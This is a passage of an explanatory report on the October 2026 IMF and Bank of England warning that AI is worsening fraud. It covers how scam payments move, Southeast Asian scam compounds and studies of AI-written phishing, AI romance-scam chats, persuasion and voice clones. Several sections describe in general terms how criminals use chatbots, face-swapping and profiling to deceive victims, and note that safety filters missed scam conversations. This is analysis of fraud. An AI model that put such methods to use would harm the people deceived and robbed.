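# The October 2026 warning by Georgieva and Bailey that AI-driven fraud could erode trust in finance

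## Who gave the warning, and what kind of fraud is it about?

Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, warned on 14 October 2026 that artificial intelligence is making fraud worse and that this could undermine people's trust in finance. They were speaking at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok, at the launch of the Bangkok Blueprint, a framework of 12 considerations for countries that want to reduce cyber-enabled fraud. Cyber-enabled fraud means deceiving people for money through phones, the internet or digital payments.

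### Why economic institutions speak about fraud

The IMF monitors the economies of its members, which include almost every country in the world, and lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. The World Bank finances development in poorer countries. The Bank of England is the United Kingdom's central bank. It sets interest rates, supervises banks and insurers, and oversees the stability of the country's financial system. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009, after the global financial crisis, to coordinate financial regulators. The FSB's recommendations have no legal force until its members adopt them in their own rules. Bailey spoke at the launch as FSB chair, according to Bangkokbiznews' *เหตุฉ้อโกงชนวนวิกฤติระดับมหภาค ไทยชู “Bangkok Blueprint” สู่ความร่วมมือโลก* (2026), a report in a Thai business daily.

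None of these bodies pursues fraudsters, and until recently most of them left the subject to the police and consumer protection agencies. They argue for taking it up because fraud can damage trust. In *The Bangkok Blueprint for Fraud-Resilient Financial Services* (2026), the World Bank describes losses large enough to hurt households and businesses and to "potentially undermine trust in the financial system". It treats that trust as the foundation of financial inclusion (the share of people who have and use formal accounts, payments, savings and credit) and financial stability (the ability of the financial system to keep working through shocks). A payment app is useful only to people who believe that their money will go where they send it and stay where they leave it, and people who stop believing this can go back to cash. The word "potentially" leaves open whether they actually do so, and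 in what numbers.

The institutions also have a more specific reason to worry, because they helped build the system that fraudsters now exploit. In 2018 the IMF and the World Bank issued the Bali Fintech Agenda, a set of policy considerations for governments that wanted the benefits of digital finance while managing its risks. The World Bank now says the digitalisation that followed broadened access to financial services but also increased the scale, speed and sophistication of fraud. The FSB similarly helps run a G20 programme, begun in 2020, to make cross-border payments faster, cheaper and more transparent. In *Enhancing Cross-Border Payments* (2026), the PIE task force, a group of industry representatives attached to that programme, urged authorities to deal with fraud in fast cross-border payments before their volume becomes significant. It noted that cross-border transactions accounted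 for 71% of card payment fraud in Europe in 2023.

Before the Bangkok meetings, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2026), which sets international standards against money laundering, had reported that 156 jurisdictions, or 90% of those it has assessed, have flagged fraud as a risk. It also reported that fraud makes up more than 40% of all crimes in the United Kingdom and that scam cases in Singapore rose by 61% in two years. These figures show how common fraud has become, but not whether anyone has lost faith in banks. The IMF had also published a working paper in March, *The Rise of Cyber Events and Digital Fraud in the Financial Sector* (2026), which found that bank transfers and credit cards feature prominently in scam payments and that developing economies lose more relative to their size.

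CGAP, a research partnership housed at the World Bank that works on financial services for poor people, thinks such bodies can mostly contribute common principles and practical guidance. Guidance alone may not achieve much, since CGAP also says the resources now available for protecting consumers in emerging and developing economies are "grossly insufficient".

### Unauthorised and authorised fraud

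In unauthorised fraud, money leaves an account without the customer's consent. Thailand had a wave of it involving what the local press called "money-sucking apps". A victim installs what looks like an ordinary app, which gives criminals control of the phone, and they open the banking app and empty the account. Cases peaked at 7,444 in 2023, and the Bank of Thailand, the country's central bank, reported none since the start of 2025, according to The Nation's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams*.

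In authorised fraud, which most people call a scam, the victim makes the payment. For example, a man phones a woman, claims to be a police officer and says criminals are using her bank account. He tells her to move her savings to a "safe" account while he investigates, and she logs in and makes the transfer herself.

Both cases involve deception, since the owner of the phone was tricked into installing the app, but they differ in who gives the payment order. Banks use passwords, fingerprints and one-time codes to check that the person giving the order is the customer. These checks can work well against a thief with a stolen password. They don't help in the case of the false police officer, because the customer gives the order herself, on her own phone, with her own fingerprint. To stop her payment, the bank has to judge whether she is making a mistake, without hearing the phone call. The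 difference also affects who pays afterwards, since a bank can plausibly argue that it only did what its customer told it to do.

The World Bank describes cyber-enabled fraud as increasingly authorised fraud. One plausible explanation is that better security has made breaking into accounts harder than deceiving customers. A convincing message, voice or face is most useful to criminals in this kind of fraud, so this is also where AI has the most obvious use.

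### The path of a scam payment

In an invented example, a shop owner in Bangkok sees a social media advertisement for an investment club and loses 200,000 baht (about $6,000) to it over the following weeks.

The fraud begins with contact between the fraudster and the victim, before any bank is involved. The World Bank points out that fraud often starts outside the financial sector, on social media and other digital platforms, shopping sites and telephone networks. This is the best stage at which to stop it, because no money has moved. A platform can check who is paying for an advertisement or take it down, and a telephone company can block a number. The victim's bank can do nothing yet, because it has no way of knowing about the conversation.

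In the next stage, persuasion, someone from the club writes to her every day, answers her questions and helps her open an account on a trading website that the criminals control. She puts in a little money and sees it grow on the screen. Large scam operations divide this work as a company would, with separate units to find targets, write scripts and move the money, according to UN Geneva's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026). At this stage, only the shop owner and anyone she confides in can stop the fraud.

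She then opens her banking app and sends 200,000 baht by instant payment, a bank transfer that arrives within seconds and is hard to reverse. Her bank's one chance to stop the fraud comes just before the money leaves. It can check whether the name she typed matches the name on the receiving account (a service known as confirmation of payee), compare the payment with her usual habits, show her a warning, or hold the transfer for a few hours. Each of these measures has limits. For example, a name check fails if the criminals give her the account holder's real name and a story to explain it. The PIE task force found that checks before payment are still at an early stage of development, and that they both miss frauds and delay honest payments. It also wants regulators to let banks pause suspicious transactions without liability to their customers. Banks and payment firms have an obvious interest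 in that request, but a bank that holds up a legitimate house purchase does have to deal with an angry customer and perhaps a legal claim.

The money lands in a mule account, which criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. Some holders knowingly rent or sell their accounts, while others have been deceived or don't know that an account exists in their name. The mule account puts another person between the victim and the thief, but it also gives the receiving bank a chance to intervene. For example, a bank monitoring a student's account that normally holds a few thousand baht could notice if it received 200,000 and emptied within minutes. The Bank of Thailand had dealt with more than 2.8 million mule accounts by the time of The Nation's report.

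From there the money leaves the banking system or the country. Scam profits usually pass through mule accounts into cryptocurrency, move across several crypto wallets to brokers who trade outside the exchanges, and return to ordinary banks as money that looks clean, according to *A Wicked Problem* (2026) by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). Some criminals skip the first steps and have victims pay directly in crypto, according to the law firm Dudkowiak's summary of FATF's work. The last good chance to stop the money is at the exchange that converts it, if the exchange knows its customers and responds quickly. Once the coins are in a wallet that only the criminals control, no company can reverse the transfer.

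Recovery becomes harder within minutes because the money splits up. Right after the shop owner pays, all 200,000 baht is in one account, and a single freeze would save it. If the criminals then send 50,000 baht to each of four more mule accounts at four other banks, five banks have to act, and each can see only its own part of the trail. If two of the four mules have already bought crypto, half the money has left the banking system, and the bank that received the first transfer may not know it. CMS's *FATF warnings on risks of cyber enabled fraud*, another law firm's summary, lists rapid suspension of payments among the tools that FATF recommends.

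The law also causes delays. Privacy rules differ from country to country, and anti-money-laundering laws often contain "tipping-off" provisions, which restrict what a bank may tell others about a suspicious transaction. The PIE task force says banks cannot follow mule accounts across borders because the rules are fragmented, and it wants lawmakers to revisit the tipping-off provisions. Police who need help from another country request legal assistance case by case, according to *Digital fraud*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. This process is too slow to keep up with instant payments.

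Authorised fraud is also harder to stop because victims may take longer to report it. A customer who finds her account empty calls the bank at once, but the shop owner thinks she has made an investment and may not report anything until she tries to withdraw her profits weeks later. By then it is far too late for a freeze, which would have worked only within minutes.

### Why Bangkok

Thailand wanted the subject on the agenda. The Nation reported that, before the meetings, a Bank of Thailand official called digital fraud the most pressing of three risks to the region's financial systems and said that two-thirds of the world's fraud and scam cases occur in the region. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) put 2025 scam losses across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at at least $88 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Crime gangs snare more than $113b in scams in Asia-Pacific,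 UN says* (2026).

Much of the world's scamming also takes place in the region. The industry developed in the countries along the Mekong river, and 74% of known scam compounds are still there, according to OHCHR, based on satellite imagery and reports from the ground. Some operations fit into a flat or a hotel, while the largest are walled towns of more than 500 acres, with armed guards, supermarkets, restaurants and casinos. Several are just across Thailand's borders. In early 2025 Thai authorities cut electricity, internet access and fuel to border compounds, and that February about 7,000 people came out of scam operations along the Myanmar border in just over two weeks.

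Many of the people who send the messages are victims too. Recruiters advertise well-paid office jobs, but applicants arrive to find that the work is fraud and that guards take their passports. One Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound, UN Geneva reported. OHCHR cites estimates of a total workforce of at least 300,000 people from 66 countries, including managers and willing scammers. The office believes that criminals deceived the majority about the job or its conditions, but it has no exact share, partly because authorities do not screen everyone they release. Its own evidence comes mainly from interviews with 19 survivors, together with written statements and the testimony of several dozen others. This evidence strongly supports its account of torture and forced labour inside the compounds, but provides much weaker support for any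 figure about the industry as a whole.

The person who typed the messages to the shop owner may be a prisoner in one of the compounds, and the organisers can replace that person within days, so catching the sender may not stop the fraud. Delphine Schantz, UNODC's representative for the region, compared the business to corporate franchising, with specialised departments for laundering money, trafficking people and harvesting data. The UNODC report that AsiaOne covered found that recent police pressure has displaced the gangs without dismantling them. Some have moved from Myanmar and Laos to East Timor, Pacific island states and parts of Africa in search of weak regulation. Their job advertisements now ask for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and Swedish.

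## What exactly did Georgieva and Bailey say in Bangkok?

Georgieva and Bailey spoke on a panel at Bangkok's Queen Sirikit National Convention Centre. The other two speakers were Anshula Kant, the World Bank Group's managing director and chief financial officer, and Soraya Hakuziyaremye, the governor of Rwanda's central bank. The moderator was Josh Lipsky of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, according to the Thai news site ThaiPublica (2026). Thailand's finance minister, Ekniti Nitithanprapas, opened the event. He traced digital fraud from the chain emails of the early 2000s to deepfakes (AI-made images, voices or videos that imitate real people), and complained that criminals work across borders while governments still respond mostly one country at a time.

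The World Bank has posted a recording of the launch, but the remarks have circulated mainly through short press reports. Several are in Thai, so their reporters translated the remarks as well as shortening them. The reports agree on the main points but differ on some details. Summaries also tend to merge the speakers into a single warning, although Georgieva was mostly worried that people would abandon digital finance, while Bailey spoke more about the technology and the social media companies that carry the scams.

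### Georgieva on trust and cash

Georgieva argued that fraud is no longer only a matter of consumer protection and policing. The Thai outlet Bangkokbiznews reported that she called fraud a systemic risk that directly affects macroeconomic stability. PostToday, another Thai outlet, reported in *ผู้นำองค์กรการเงินโลก ชู Bangkok Blueprint ผนึกกำลังสกัดภัยฉ้อโกงไซเบอร์* (2026) that she said fraud inevitably affects financial stability and the economy, both nationally and worldwide.

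Both versions go further than the World Bank's own summary of the Blueprint, which calls fraud "a systemic policy challenge", meaning a problem that many authorities have to tackle together. Central bankers normally use "systemic risk" for a danger that could disrupt the whole financial system. Credit card theft, for example, needs cooperation between banks, shops and police in many countries, but it has never come close to bringing down a banking system. A single translated word is weak evidence, but the World Bank also wrote only that losses can "potentially" undermine trust, and Georgieva is not that cautious in either Thai report.

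Her reasoning began with people whom digital finance has brought into the banking system for the first time. If they stop believing that their identity and money are safe, PostToday reported, they may refuse digital services and go back to keeping cash under the bed, which would hold back the economy. In the milder English-language account in AsiaOne's *IMF, World Bank launch 'Bangkok Blueprint' to fight cyber fraud* (2026), she said that the spread of cyber fraud threatens to reverse the gains digital finance has made.

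She said Bangkok's street-food sellers, for example, would suffer badly if trust broke down, because digital finance helps small traders get credit. She may have been thinking of how a noodle seller who takes payments by phone builds up a record of sales, which a lender can use to decide whether to give her a loan. If fraud scares customers back to cash, that record stops growing and the seller will find it harder to borrow. This argument is stronger than the one about cash under the bed because it explains how fraud could harm people who were never defrauded, but it depends on customers changing how they pay.

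According to Bangkokbiznews, Georgieva said AI is becoming a tool that increases the scale and severity of fraud. She then cited an estimate that digital fraud causes worldwide losses of $500 billion to $1 trillion a year. That estimate covers all digital fraud, so it doesn't show how much AI adds.

### The refrigerators in France

Georgieva also told a story about hackers in France who broke into a shop's refrigerator controls and raised the temperature until the food spoiled and the shop had to throw it all away. PostToday presented the story as a sign that AI and other new technologies are making fraud more widespread and more severe.

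As PostToday tells it, however, this was sabotage. Fraud involves deceiving someone for money, and in this story nobody deceives the shopkeeper or gets paid. It would have been extortion if the hackers had demanded money to leave the refrigerators alone, and it could have been fraud if the owner had secretly arranged the attack to claim on the insurance, but PostToday mentions neither. AI also has no clear role in the story, since the hackers used "digital tools", which could mean just a stolen password.

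Georgieva's refrigerator example mixes up hacking and scams. An attack on a bank's computers can affect all its customers at once, while a scammer has to persuade each victim. Evidence that AI helps hackers break into systems is therefore weak evidence that it helps scammers persuade people, although hackers do sometimes steal personal data that scammers later use. Georgieva may have meant only that criminals can now reach many everyday objects through the internet, which the refrigerators illustrate well.

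### Three principles, in two versions

Georgieva proposed three principles for governments. First, leaders should make clear that fraud is urgent and adopt a national strategy. Second, they should put prevention ahead of repair, because stopping a fraud costs far less than compensating its victims. The two Thai reports agree on both.

Bangkokbiznews and PostToday disagree about the third. Bangkokbiznews reported that Georgieva wanted responsibility spread across the whole of society instead of resting on the central bank alone. PostToday reported that she wanted the parties to design a fair and well-governed system for compensating victims. She may have said both, but the positions are different, since a telephone company could accept a share of the responsibility by blocking suspicious numbers and still refuse to compensate victims. Only PostToday reported that she called for a compensation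 system, so any claim that she supports making more companies pay depends on that report.

### Kant on families

Kant spoke about what fraud does to households. She recalled that after the pandemic, street vendors and vegetable sellers in India began to take payments through printed QR codes, which even people who cannot read could use safely. Such families have no savings to absorb a loss, so a single scam can become a crisis for the whole household. She added that doctors and other educated people also fall for scams, for example when a caller talks them into revealing a one-time code.

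She wanted firms to build protection into financial products from the start. She also wanted banks to go beyond "know your customer", the identity checks they make when someone opens an account, to what she called "know your transaction", which means monitoring how the account is used. A student who later rents out his account to criminals can pass an identity check because he is who he claims to be. Kant also praised Thailand's round-the-clock anti-scam centre and credited it with reducing victims' losses by more than 42%.

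### Bailey on money, machines and platforms

Speaking as FSB chair, Bailey said the main challenge was to maintain trust in money and technology, with people supervising and controlling the technology, according to Bangkokbiznews. Most of the English quotations come from the London newspaper City AM. *Bailey demands crackdown on 'downright criminal' social media fraud* (Koopman, 2026) quoted him as saying, "If we don't have trust in money, we don't operate as a society".

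People can lose one of his two kinds of trust and keep the other. A woman who empties her account and puts the banknotes under her bed has lost trust in her bank, or in its app, but she still trusts the banknotes. Georgieva's fear about a return to cash is therefore mostly about trust in technology. Bailey's sentence about society describes something much worse, in which people no longer accept the currency at all, as happens in hyperinflation. Economists count bank deposits as money, so a rush into cash would damage trust in that form of it. But no one on the panel suggested that fraud could make people refuse pounds or baht.

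Bailey also mentioned news reports about the spread of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and the possibility that they could take over everyday digital devices. Like the refrigerators, this is about controlling machines, but it has a clearer link to fraud because someone who controls a phone may also control its banking app. Thai criminals emptied accounts this way with their "money-sucking apps", without using AI agents.

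Bailey was most critical of social media companies. He said their platforms are open to everybody and carry "the good, the bad and the incredibly ugly, and downright criminal and terrible", with "no real liability" for any of it. He contrasted them with newspapers, which are legally responsible for what they publish. He said the companies have to get involved because much of the fraud passes through social media and finance cannot solve the problem alone. Bailey can't require them to act, since the Bank of England has no authority over social media.

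Koopman's quotes from Bailey don't mention AI. AI appears in her summary, where she writes that he warned about the spread of scams and AI-generated content, and in the Thai account of his remark about agents. The claim that AI is making fraud worse therefore rests mainly on Georgieva's words. Bailey's complaint about platforms doesn't depend on whether criminals use AI to write their advertisements.

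According to Bangkokbiznews, Bailey also admitted that the G20 programme for faster cross-border payments had missed its original deadline and run into new obstacles, and promised that Britain would keep pushing it when it chairs the G20 in 2027. He said faster payments were useless if they were unsafe and made fraud easier, a notable condition from the chair of a body that has promoted speed since 2020.

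### The fake fight with Nigel Farage

Bailey had recent experience of the problem. In June 2026, advertisements on X carried AI-generated images of an invented fight between him and Nigel Farage, the leader of the political party Reform UK. Koopman reported that the advertisements directed people to fraudulent websites, and Bailey has said that the Bank found it "very hard" to track them down and remove them.

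The images were presumably bait. They only had to make people curious enough to click, and the website could then persuade them to invest. Someone with photo-editing software could have faked such a picture twenty years ago, but it probably takes much less work with an image generator, so criminals can put up a new version as soon as a platform takes down the old one.

The case is better evidence for Bailey's point about platforms than for any claim about the damage AI does. The Bank of England has lawyers, a press office and easy access to ministers. If it struggled to get the advertisements removed, a private person whose face appears in one has little chance of doing so. But Koopman gives no figure for how many people clicked or lost money, and the images could have spread widely without earning the criminals much.

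### What else they said about AI in 2026

Fraud is only one of the dangers Georgieva and Bailey have linked to AI this year, and in most of their other statements they put a different one first.

Cyberattacks have come up most often. In June, Georgieva described Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as "just the beginning" and called for urgent international cooperation on cybersecurity (Stan, 2026, *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*). On 31 August, Bailey published a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He called cyber risk the most urgent concern because the most advanced AI could make attacks faster, wider, easier and cheaper, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). He wrote that these risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). In September, he called the latest advances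 an "OMG moment" for cyber crime.

Bailey has also worried about investors. The letter warned of a disorderly fall in financial markets, and on 1 October he returned to the subject, saying that "not everybody always wins". Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, reported that the Bank had counted about $450 billion of AI-related debt issued this year. If that debt goes bad, lenders will lose money even if nobody has committed a crime.

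A day earlier, Popowicz (2026) had reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that Bailey wanted a way to shut down AI systems to be in place before formal rules arrive. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, said at the time that technology was increasing the risks to stability and making them more intertwined. A kill switch could help if a bank's own AI system went wrong, but it would do little about scams, because criminals can run freely available models on their own computers without one.

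Two days after the panel, Georgieva said that the risks of AI may exceed its opportunities without adequate safeguards and an ethical framework. She favoured a mixture of industry self-regulation and input from key governments, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026). This is somewhat at odds with Bailey's complaint about platforms that answer to nobody, although she was talking about AI in general and he was talking about social media. On 17 October she mentioned fraud again, telling regulators to watch for it along with cyberattacks and dangers from non-bank lenders and investors, as iefimerida.gr's *ΔΝΤ* (2026) reported. Central Banking's *Georgieva* (2026) described her attitude to AI over the week as ambivalent, in contrast to the cautious optimism of Tiff Macklem, the head of Canada's central bank.

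### Four claims to test

The warning combines four claims, and the evidence for one does not automatically support the next.

1. AI makes fraud worse. Georgieva made this claim most directly. To support it, researchers would have to show that AI lets criminals reach more people, deceive a larger share of them or take more from each. A rise in fraud during the years in which AI spread is not enough, because instant payments and scam compounds spread in the same years.

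2. The losses are large. Georgieva's estimate has an upper end twice as high as its lower end, which suggests that nobody has counted very precisely. This claim could also be true if AI had no part in the losses at all.

3. Fraud drives people out of formal finance. Georgieva said that it may. The best evidence would be people closing accounts, moving savings into cash or making fewer digital payments after a fraud, whether they were victims or had only heard about it. Surveys in which people report less trust are weaker evidence, since many people distrust their bank and go on using it. Kant's own figures are a difficulty for the claim. She said that the share of adults in emerging markets with an account had risen from 40% to 75% in 15 years, a period in which fraud was growing too. Fraud may have slowed that rise, but it plainly didn't stop it.

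4. Fraud threatens financial stability. This is the most ambitious claim, and it needs a route by which many separate thefts could damage the system as a whole. For example, customers might withdraw their deposits faster than a bank could pay them out, or the cost of compensating victims might exhaust a bank's capital. A loss of $6,000 can ruin a shop owner and still be far too small for her bank to notice, so the total matters less here than how quickly the losses arrive and how many of them fall on the same institution.

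## How does AI make fraud faster, wider and more costly?

Scammers spend much of their time on routine office work, such as looking people up, writing to them, answering their replies and keeping a false story consistent for weeks. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, do this work quickly and cheaply, which makes them useful to criminals. It is harder to establish whether criminals deceive more people as a result, because even the best experiments stop well before anyone loses their savings.

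### What AI changes at each stage

To write convincingly to a particular person, a criminal has to find out where she works, what interests her and whom she knows. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a program that gathered this information from public web pages. They used it in a trial of phishing, which means posing as a trusted sender to get people to click a link or give away a password. The program's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. When the researchers did the same job by hand for four people, they spent about 23 minutes per person on the research and another ten on the email. The program did both for about four cents per person, which makes it practical to target strangers who may have no money and on whom few criminals would spend half an hour.

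AI also helps criminals write the first message, especially when they don't share a language with the target. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance by text message and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Workers said they used chatbots to write to people in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. AI translation probably has limits, since the gangs' recent job advertisements still ask for German and Swedish speakers.

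The long conversation that follows takes up most of the labour. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and building trust, mostly from scripts. The researchers asked specifically about AI from late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used a chatbot every day. They mainly used it to polish their wording, translate, and draft replies based on earlier messages. Only a minority described anything more automated, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. The researchers heard of no operation in which AI handled the whole trust-building stage.

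Impersonation has changed the most. Criminals have always been able to sign a letter with someone else's name, but until recently they could hardly phone an employee in her manager's voice. A cautious victim of a romance scam might ask for a video call to check that the person in the photographs exists. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they routinely passed this test with brief calls in which software replaced the scam worker's face. After such a call, the victim trusts the scammer more than if she had never asked for one.

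Criminals also need bank accounts to receive the money, so they have to get past identity checks. Women's World Banking's *Socially Engineered Financial Fraud and Scams*, a policy brief from July 2026, describes criminals using AI-made proof of identity to open accounts in the names of people who do not exist. This works best where banks ask for little when a customer signs up, as they often do to reach people without formal papers. An early case came from Hong Kong, where the government said a gang had used stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. The case involved only about HK$200,000 (roughly $26,000), and police arrested nine people.

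Some in the industry make much larger claims. At a conference in Bangkok in April 2026, the head of an identity-verification company said that virtually all identity fraud attempts in 2025 used AI-generated images, The Nation reported. His company sells protection against such images, and criminals don't need fake images when they rent mule accounts from real people.

### A simple model of the fraudster's profit

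These savings affect whom it pays to target. A fraudster's average profit per person contacted can be written as

p(gL − h) − c

Here p is the chance that a person who is contacted replies, g is the chance that someone who replies eventually pays, and L is the sum taken from each person who pays. The cost of contacting each person is c, and the cost of handling each person who replies is h. The handling cost is mostly wages, food and supervision for the workers who keep up the conversation.

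In an invented example, a gang messages a million people at one cent each. One person in 500 replies, and one in 20 of those who reply loses $1,500, so the gang gets 2,000 replies and takes $150,000 from 100 victims. If handling each person who replies costs $50, the gang spends $100,000 on conversations and $10,000 on messages, and keeps $40,000. If AI cuts the handling cost to $5, the gang spends only $10,000 on conversations and keeps $130,000 from the same 100 victims.

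| Invented example | Handling costs $50 | Handling costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per person contacted | $0.04 | $0.13 |
| Smallest sum worth pursuing | $1,100 | $200 |
| Share of repliers who must pay for the gang to break even, at $1,500 each | 3.7% | 0.7% |

The smallest sum worth pursuing is the L at which profit is zero, or (h + c/p)/g. That is $55 divided by 0.05, or $1,100, with the expensive conversation, and $10 divided by 0.05, or $200, with the cheap one. Someone who could lose at most $300 is therefore not worth the first gang's time. Such people bring in an average of $15 per reply, but they cost the first gang $50 and the second only $5.

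Real scammers do sort people in this way. Gressel and colleagues found that workers ask early on about a target's job, family and investments, and drop people with little money because the weeks of conversation take so much labour. Poverty has therefore given some protection against this kind of scam, and cheaper conversation would remove it. That would make Anshula Kant's point in Bangkok about families with no savings to absorb a loss more pressing. Sceptical people would lose some protection too, because a gang that spends little on each target can keep talking to people who will probably never pay.

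Cheaper messages matter much less here. If the cost of contact fell from one cent to a tenth of a cent while handling still cost $50, profit would rise only from $0.040 to $0.049 per person, and the smallest sum worth pursuing would be $1,010. Sending spam was already nearly free before AI, and the expensive part was paying someone to answer replies.

The model leaves out police, banks that stop payments, and rival gangs writing to the same people until nobody replies. It also omits scams that need no conversation, such as a fake delivery fee of a few dollars, which already reach rich and poor alike. The fall from $50 to $5 is an assumption. Women's World Banking cites a 2026 Interpol assessment that fraud schemes using AI can be more than four times as profitable as traditional ones, but this doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, because the best-organised gangs may have adopted it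 first.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

Researchers have tested the first message in a fraud more than any other stage, because they can send a harmless imitation and count the clicks. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier trial by some of Heiding's team, between 30% and 44% of people clicked links in emails written by AI, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that followed a set of expert rules.

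A year later, the gap between AI and human experts had closed. Heiding and colleagues randomly assigned 101 people to four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked, so the human check added almost nothing.

With about 25 people in each group, however, each of the higher figures has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The comparison was also uneven, because the AI wrote each person a separate email based on their profile, while the experts wrote one email about research jobs for their whole group. The trial therefore shows that AI that uses personal research can match an expert who doesn't. That would worry many companies and universities, but it doesn't show that AI is the better writer.

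The participants had signed up at universities for a $5 gift card and expected targeted marketing emails, so they had some reason to click. A click alone also costs the victim no money. In the same paper, the researchers estimated what phishing would earn by assuming that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff, a figure they borrowed from ordinary online marketing because they had no better one. On that assumption, and at Russian wages, the human experts would lose about $2 an hour and the automated system would make about $95. The calculation probably exaggerates the advantage of AI, because it counted half an hour of work for each expert email, while in the trial one email had served everybody in the group.

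Newer studies have mostly measured people's opinions of phishing emails instead of their clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants gave AI-written emails an average realism score of 4.17, against 3.77 for real phishing emails from an industry archive, and found them less suspicious. Personal detail seemed to matter most. Seven of the ten most suspicious AI emails had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. But people rating emails for a study read them more carefully than people clearing an inbox, and someone who says an email looks real may still not act on it.

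Personal details can also expose a message as fake if they are wrong or out of date, such as a mention of the wrong project or a colleague who left last year. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which asked people to judge AI emails containing four increasing amounts of workplace information, warns that cheap messages are not necessarily convincing. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI phishing, includes work in which emails written by people were more effective than those written by AI. There is good evidence that AI can produce competent phishing at very low cost, but much weaker evidence that it produces better phishing than a skilled criminal.

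### A week of friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues also simulated a romance scam. They told 22 volunteers to expect a week of text chats with two people, as part of a study of how people form relationships online. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI system designed to write like one, with short messages, small typing errors and plausible delays. Both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

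The AI got 46% of them (about ten people) to do so, compared with 18% (about four) for the human partners. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. One called it "a very good listener". This seems plausible, since software can respond to every message without the distractions a person might have.

The human partners, however, were university staff with six hours of training who did the job as part of their normal duties. A worker in a compound may have months of practice and faces a beating if he misses his target. The AI also recommended a productivity tool while the people recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. Most importantly, nobody had to hand over money. Installing a free app for a pleasant acquaintance is a small favour, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the ten would have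 invested their savings.

The researchers ran romance-baiting conversations through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. For most of the scam, the messages are as harmless as they look, because a scammer who asks about someone's day sends much the same text as a friend would.

### Persuasion with real money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy questions in chats that lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000.

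In another of their experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and chatted with either an AI or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years. They could then give any part of the £1 to the charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

This is the best evidence that AI can persuade people to give away money, but the participants were donating a pound they had just been given to a real, well-known charity. People may be more careful with $5,000 of their own savings. The participants had also already agreed to talk to a stranger, whereas a scammer must first get a victim to do so.

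The researchers attributed the AI's advantage in the debates largely to how much information it supplied. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The result applies less well to romance scams, because a supposed girlfriend who sends 300 faultless words within a second is obviously a machine. A fake investment adviser or customer service desk could use the full advantage, since people expect long, prompt answers from such services and may not mind if software writes them.

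False claims also persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were almost no better at sensing that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. Both findings would suit a fraudster. The effects faded, and about four and a half months later neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable influence on a new decision to donate. This is a serious weakness for a political campaign, but a scammer only needs the victim to stay persuaded until she has sent the money.

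### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

People can mistake a cloned voice for the real person's. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) tested 604 listeners using recordings of 220 speakers and clones made with a commercial service. About half of the listeners heard two clips and had to say whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that person, they said yes about 80% of the time. They rarely said yes when the clips came from two different people with similar voices, so they were not just saying yes to everything.

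The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-made. They were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People can hear a difference, but not reliably enough to depend on it when their savings are at risk.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) asked 22 listeners whether the opening lines of scam calls, such as a warning from a bank, were spoken by a person or an AI. The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They took pauses and filler words like "um" as signs of a human speaker, but the AI clips had those too. The study used only two AI voices and two human ones, and the human speakers may have sounded stilted because they were reading from a script with the hesitations written in. The result is a good reason not to rely on hesitations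 to identify a human caller, but it is a poor estimate of how often people fall for fake calls in general.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also concludes that unaided listeners are unreliable, and adds that context affects their judgement. Real calls differ from the experiments in ways that could make a fake easier or harder to detect. The listeners in the experiments heard strangers, often for only a few seconds, whereas a mother has known her son's voice for decades. But most of the listeners knew that some voices might be fake. A mother who hears her son crying that he has had an accident has had no such warning, and fear may make her less critical. Unlike the volunteers, though, she can hang up and ring her son.

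### The Arup transfer

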